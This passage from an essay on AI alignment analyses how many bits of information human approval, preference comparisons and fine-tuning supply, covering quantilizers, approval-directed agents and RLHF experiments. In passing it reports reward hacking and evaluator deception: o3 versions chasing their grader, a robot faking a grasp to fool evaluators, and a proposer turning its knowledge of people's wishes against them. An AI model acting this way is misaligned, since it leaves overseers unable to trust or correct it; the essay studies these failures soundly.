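
According to *When to use quantilization*, the guarantee suits situations in which an action can turn out much worse than expected but not much better. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) considers two other cases. If losses have a limit but gains don't, either copying the base distribution or choosing the highest-ranked action gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying gives any guarantee.

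Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recordings of people as the base distribution. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving without falling over. In all three tasks, systems that maximized the score did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. Only the strictest quantilizer, which used the best 1% of recordings, clearly beat plain imitation of people, and only with the hopping robot. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The results are suggestive at best because each system had only five training runs, and the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers.

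MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. If a system picks each of ten steps from the best tenth of the options, a particular sequence can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Stepwise approval has the same weakness. A council that rejects half of the random proposals at each of 33 steps can make a harmful sequence 8.6 billion times as likely, the same increase as if it had selected a whole plan with 33 bits.

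The guarantee also depends on a base distribution that people can trust. Wentworth argues in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that most plans that work acquire power in ways that are bad for people. If so, choosing at random from all the plans that work is unsafe. Plans that a person might write are safer, but few of them are brilliant. If only one in 8.6 billion attempts by a human engineer would produce a flood scheme as good as the council needs, the guarantee allows 8.6 billion times the harm of an ordinary human scheme. The guarantee is much more useful for a scheme that one engineer in a hundred might have written.

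## When the proposer already knows what people want

The one-bit limit on a single vote assumes that the proposer starts out knowing nothing about the approver's wishes. A superintelligence would probably know a lot about them, because people reveal what they want in much of what they say, write and buy. The approver then needs to supply only what the proposer doesn't already know, and a few answers may be enough.

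### Adding knowledge to answers

Let M now stand for the proposer's model of the approver, meaning everything it has learned about their wishes before it asks anything. As before, W is what the approver wants and O is the outcome. A is now the whole series of n yes-or-no answers. The wishes can affect the outcome only through the model and the answers, so

I(W;O) ≤ I(W;M,A) = I(W;M) + I(W;A|M) ≤ I(W;M) + H(A|M) ≤ I(W;M) + n

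The first step uses the data processing inequality again. The equality splits the information into what the model contains by itself and what the answers add for someone who already has the model. The answers can add at most their own entropy, which is at most n bits. Each step is standard, but nobody seems to have published this bound for approving an AI system's plans. If the model contains no information about the approver, the limit is n bits, as it was for narrowing questions. Under final approval, log₂(n + 1) replaces n.

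Suppose the town council wants one exact flood scheme, with eleven features at eight levels each, which takes 33 bits to specify. The proposer has read decades of council minutes and worked out ten of the features. Those account for 30 bits, and three yes-or-no questions settle the last feature. At ten hours per answer, this takes 30 hours instead of 330.

Final approval gains far more from the model, because each bit in it halves the list of proposals but saves only one narrowing question. With only eight candidate schemes left, the council reaches the right one after 4.5 proposals on average. That takes 45 hours, compared with 4.9 million years for a proposer who knows nothing about what people want.

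Real knowledge is rarely so neat. Suppose instead that the proposer has a best guess for every feature. All the guesses are equally likely to be right, and if one is wrong, the other seven levels are equally likely. The council accepts only the exact scheme it wants.

| Chance that each guess is right | Bits from the model | Bits left for the answers | Chance that the first proposal is right | Bits in the answer to it |
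|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (no knowledge) | 0 | 33 | 1 in 8.6 billion | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 26.4 | 0.05% | 0.006 |
| 90% | 24.8 | 8.2 | 31% | 0.90 |
| 97% | 29.9 | 3.1 | 72% | 0.86 |
| 99.9% | 32.8 | 0.2 | 98.9% | 0.09 |

The first vote carries little at either extreme, because the answer is then easy to predict.

The bits in the model count as the council's influence because they came from its past votes and speeches, even if nobody meant them as instructions. Knowledge of wishes that every council shares, such as keeping houses dry, reduces the number of bits needed but adds nothing to I(W;M).

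*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a method that learns these two things separately. It first uses a group's preferences to learn several basic ways of scoring a language model's responses. It then represents each new user's preferences as a weighted mixture of these scores, choosing its questions based on the user's earlier answers. Five samples from a new user were enough to beat a standard reward model, and the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than standard training to perform equally well. If each sample is a choice between two responses, five of them carry at most 5 bits. In a test with real users, the personalised responses beat the default ones 67% of the time, a modest gain over the 50% that would mean no improvement.

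### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent relies on these predictions for almost every decision, and the overseer gives real ratings only occasionally, to improve them. It could therefore apply a predicted rating to each of 1,000 decisions a second, more than any person could rate.

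Christiano expected such an agent to cope better with mistakes than one that pursues a fixed goal. A capable system may resist correction if its builders get its goal slightly wrong. Christiano argued that if an overseer gives careless ratings, the agent will only act carelessly, and the overseer will notice. The agent can also ask the overseer when unsure, because it can predict that the overseer would approve of asking.

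The drawback is that such an agent only takes actions that look good to both itself and the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano's remedy was to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together.

Yes-or-no ratings suit this design badly. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that its overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour. A proposer that maximizes its chance of a yes from the town council makes the same mistake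 as the first agent. It treats a scheme that would slightly disappoint the council as no better than one that would drown the town's residents, because both would get a no.

Because the agent searches thoroughly, it is also likely to find actions that the overseer mistakenly rates highly. Christiano suggested making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that it wouldn't search for such actions unless the overseer approved of the search. This would help if the overseer could judge those steps, but a superintelligence's reasoning may be no easier to follow than its plans.

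### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using only people's choices between pairs of video clips. The robot moved at random at first. From time to time, a person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and either picked the one that looked more like a backflip, called it a tie, or said that the clips weren't comparable. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised whatever the network scored highly.

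The robot learned to backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports about 70 hours of simulated practice and describes the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback, but they probably carried somewhat less information. The researchers assumed in training that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would make 5% of their choices wrong. Leaving ties aside, that limits each choice to 0.71 bits and the total to about 640.

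OpenAI also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips directly. The formula is about 200 characters long, or 1,600 bits as plain text, and it produced a less elegant backflip than the comparisons did. Hundreds of bits are evidently enough to convey the wish for a backflip, even to a network that starts with no knowledge of it. The comparisons specified only what counted as a backflip, and the robot learned how to move its joints during its 70 hours of practice.

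Christiano and colleagues chose questions in a way that resembled narrowing down what people want. They trained three networks on different samples of people's answers, then asked people about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. The method was crude, and in some tasks choosing clips at random worked better. On eight standard robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback.

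### How few bits adapt a trained model

Language models start with far more knowledge than the robot did, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. In the discussion that produced Wentworth's password example, one commenter suggested them as a more natural case of a few bits having a large effect. A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, but fairly little optimization can make it a good one. In the commenter's view, the model already had a small but not negligible probability of behaving like a good assistant.

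The definition of selection captures part of this idea, which the commenter thought would be hard to express mathematically. If the model would behave like a good assistant one time in 1,000, picking out that behaviour takes about 10 bits, however much the assistant knows.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman, Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates how much information a model receives during reinforcement learning. In Schulman's experiments, a model attempted maths problems and received a reward for each correct answer. Each attempt could run to thousands of tokens, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so it supplied about one bit at most.

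In one run, a model with 8 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each. It received at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. Schulman therefore expected training a small add-on with 3 million parameters to work as well as retraining the whole model, and it did. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so it received at most 5.3 million bits.

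A right-or-wrong reward has the same form as a yes-or-no vote, so in principle a person could supply it. People comparing clips for Christiano and colleagues took about four seconds per answer. At that rate, 320,000 answers would take 356 hours, but at ten hours per answer they would take 1,600 working years.

Much smaller add-ons can also work. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) chose random directions in which a model's parameters could change and trained only 13 numbers that set how far to move in each. These numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training them raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 76% to 91%.

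The size of that gain is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper reports 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% for the trained one. Across the six maths tests in that comparison, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from retraining all 7.6 billion parameters.

The new bound applies here too, with the 208-bit change in place of the approver's answers. The trained model differs from the original only by those 208 bits, so training can't have added more than 208 bits of information about the tasks. However, finding the right 208 bits took far more feedback. On GSM8K, the model made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 graded attempts.

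Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tested the broader idea that models learn nearly everything in their initial training and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. They define the complexity C of a task as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The information a model holds about the task is then

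C(task) − C(task | model)

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that can use the model. In the flood example, the corresponding subtraction is 33 − 3 = 30.

To find short programs, the researchers tried prompts with worked examples, small sets of training data and small add-ons, compressing them where possible. Before adaptation, their three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Another of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. Both programs are near the low end of Steinhardt's range, since he guessed that picking out a good plan would take 1,000 to 100,000 bits.

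To gain another six percentage points on GSM8K and reach 78.4%, the largest model needed a program of about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as long as before. The smallest model kept improving until its programs reached 50 billion bits. Once models had gone through their developers' usual later training, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. But that training had included examples from the same tasks, so it may already have supplied much of the information.

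These lengths are all upper limits, since there may be shorter programs that nobody has found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also couldn't estimate C(task) without a model, so they don't know how much information the models held.

Sometimes a model needs no new human answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers had models label examples themselves, using a method that looks for labels that fit together. They then trained the models on those labels. This worked as well as training on correct labels for tasks such as checking maths solutions, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers.

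*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the same method to moral judgments, which are closer to what a council has to decide. A reward model trained without human labels was right 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, nearly as often as one trained with them. If both answers are equally common and errors are equally likely either way, each judgment gives only 0.14 to 0.20 bits about the right answer. The model's existing knowledge replaced most of what human labels would have added, but neither reward model was very accurate.

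### Knowing and aiming

Most of these experiments used tasks whose answers a program could check, and the models may already have been able to do much of the work. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may have changed only the model's style, such as by encouraging longer answers. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same result, perhaps because Qwen had already been trained on similar problems. Models have probably not been trained on flood schemes that no engineer can follow, so getting a good one may take many more bits.

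Knowing what people want also has no effect unless the proposer uses that knowledge. If the proposer knows all 33 bits and ignores them, the council can still steer only by voting. A proposer with its own aims, like the one that asked for 13.9 million, could even use the knowledge against the council.

It may take few bits to direct a proposer towards wishes it already understands. Suppose it could adopt any of 1,000 aims equally easily, and one of them is to do what the council wants. Picking out that aim takes about 10 bits, but the council's votes may be unable to supply them. Wherever the council judges correctly, a proposer that only wants approval makes the same proposals as one that wants what the council wants, so votes on those proposals carry no information about which aim it has. Where the council misjudges, its votes reward the proposer that only wants approval. Some versions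 of o3 increasingly did what they believed their grader rewarded, which is consistent with this.

If 208 bits can make a model better at maths, an equally small change might also bring out abilities nobody wants it to use. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using their measure to estimate how much easier a publicly released model makes an unsafe task.

### Preferences and mistakes

Even a perfect model of what people do may not reveal what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who can predict a person's behaviour in every situation. It describes that behaviour as p(R), where R is the person's preferences and p is a *planner*, the process that turns preferences into actions, including all its biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour but has to infer both p and R from it.

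Any preferences can fit the council's behaviour if we choose the planner to match. The council might have no preferences and simply act as it does. It might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what it does, or perfectly irrational and always do what it wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because those three absurd explanations take little more space to write down than the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, so it is probably longer. Simplicity can't even rule out the exact opposite of the truth. If a realistic planner and set of preferences explain the council's behaviour, reversing both explains it equally well and takes about as much space. A single bit would settle which version is right, but observing behaviour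 can't supply it.

If the proposer can already predict every answer, H(A|M) is zero and the bound falls to I(W;M), so more votes add no information about W. Suppose the council refuses a dam a week after one collapses abroad. The council may care deeply about safety, or it may be panicking. A proposer that foresaw the refusal still wouldn't know whether the council would be better off without the dam.

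People constantly make such judgments about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that an AI system needs some of those assumptions built in. Without them, whatever the system does could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data would solve the problem.

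Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any preferences can fit the behaviour. Their claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by examples of how complicated human biases are. Language models may have picked up many of the shared assumptions from writing in which people describe their own and others' mistakes. But anyone who relies on that writing has to assume that people describe themselves accurately, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

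### Approval as a check on the model

When the proposer's model of what people want is very good, the approver mostly confirms choices the proposer has already made. Those votes can still reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose the council refuses 1% of proposals if the model is good and half of them if it is badly wrong. A single refusal multiplies the odds that the model is badly wrong by 50, and ten approvals in a row divide them by more than 900. The council can therefore test the model with a handful of votes, which is much less work than specifying the whole scheme.

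Christiano and colleagues ran one version of their experiment with all the comparisons collected at the start of training. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons in place of a person. The network trained on them learned only part of the goal, and nobody corrected it as the system's behaviour changed. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

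Checks catch only errors the approver can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This fooled the evaluators until the researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. A council judging a flood scheme would need similar help, and might not realise this until the next flood.
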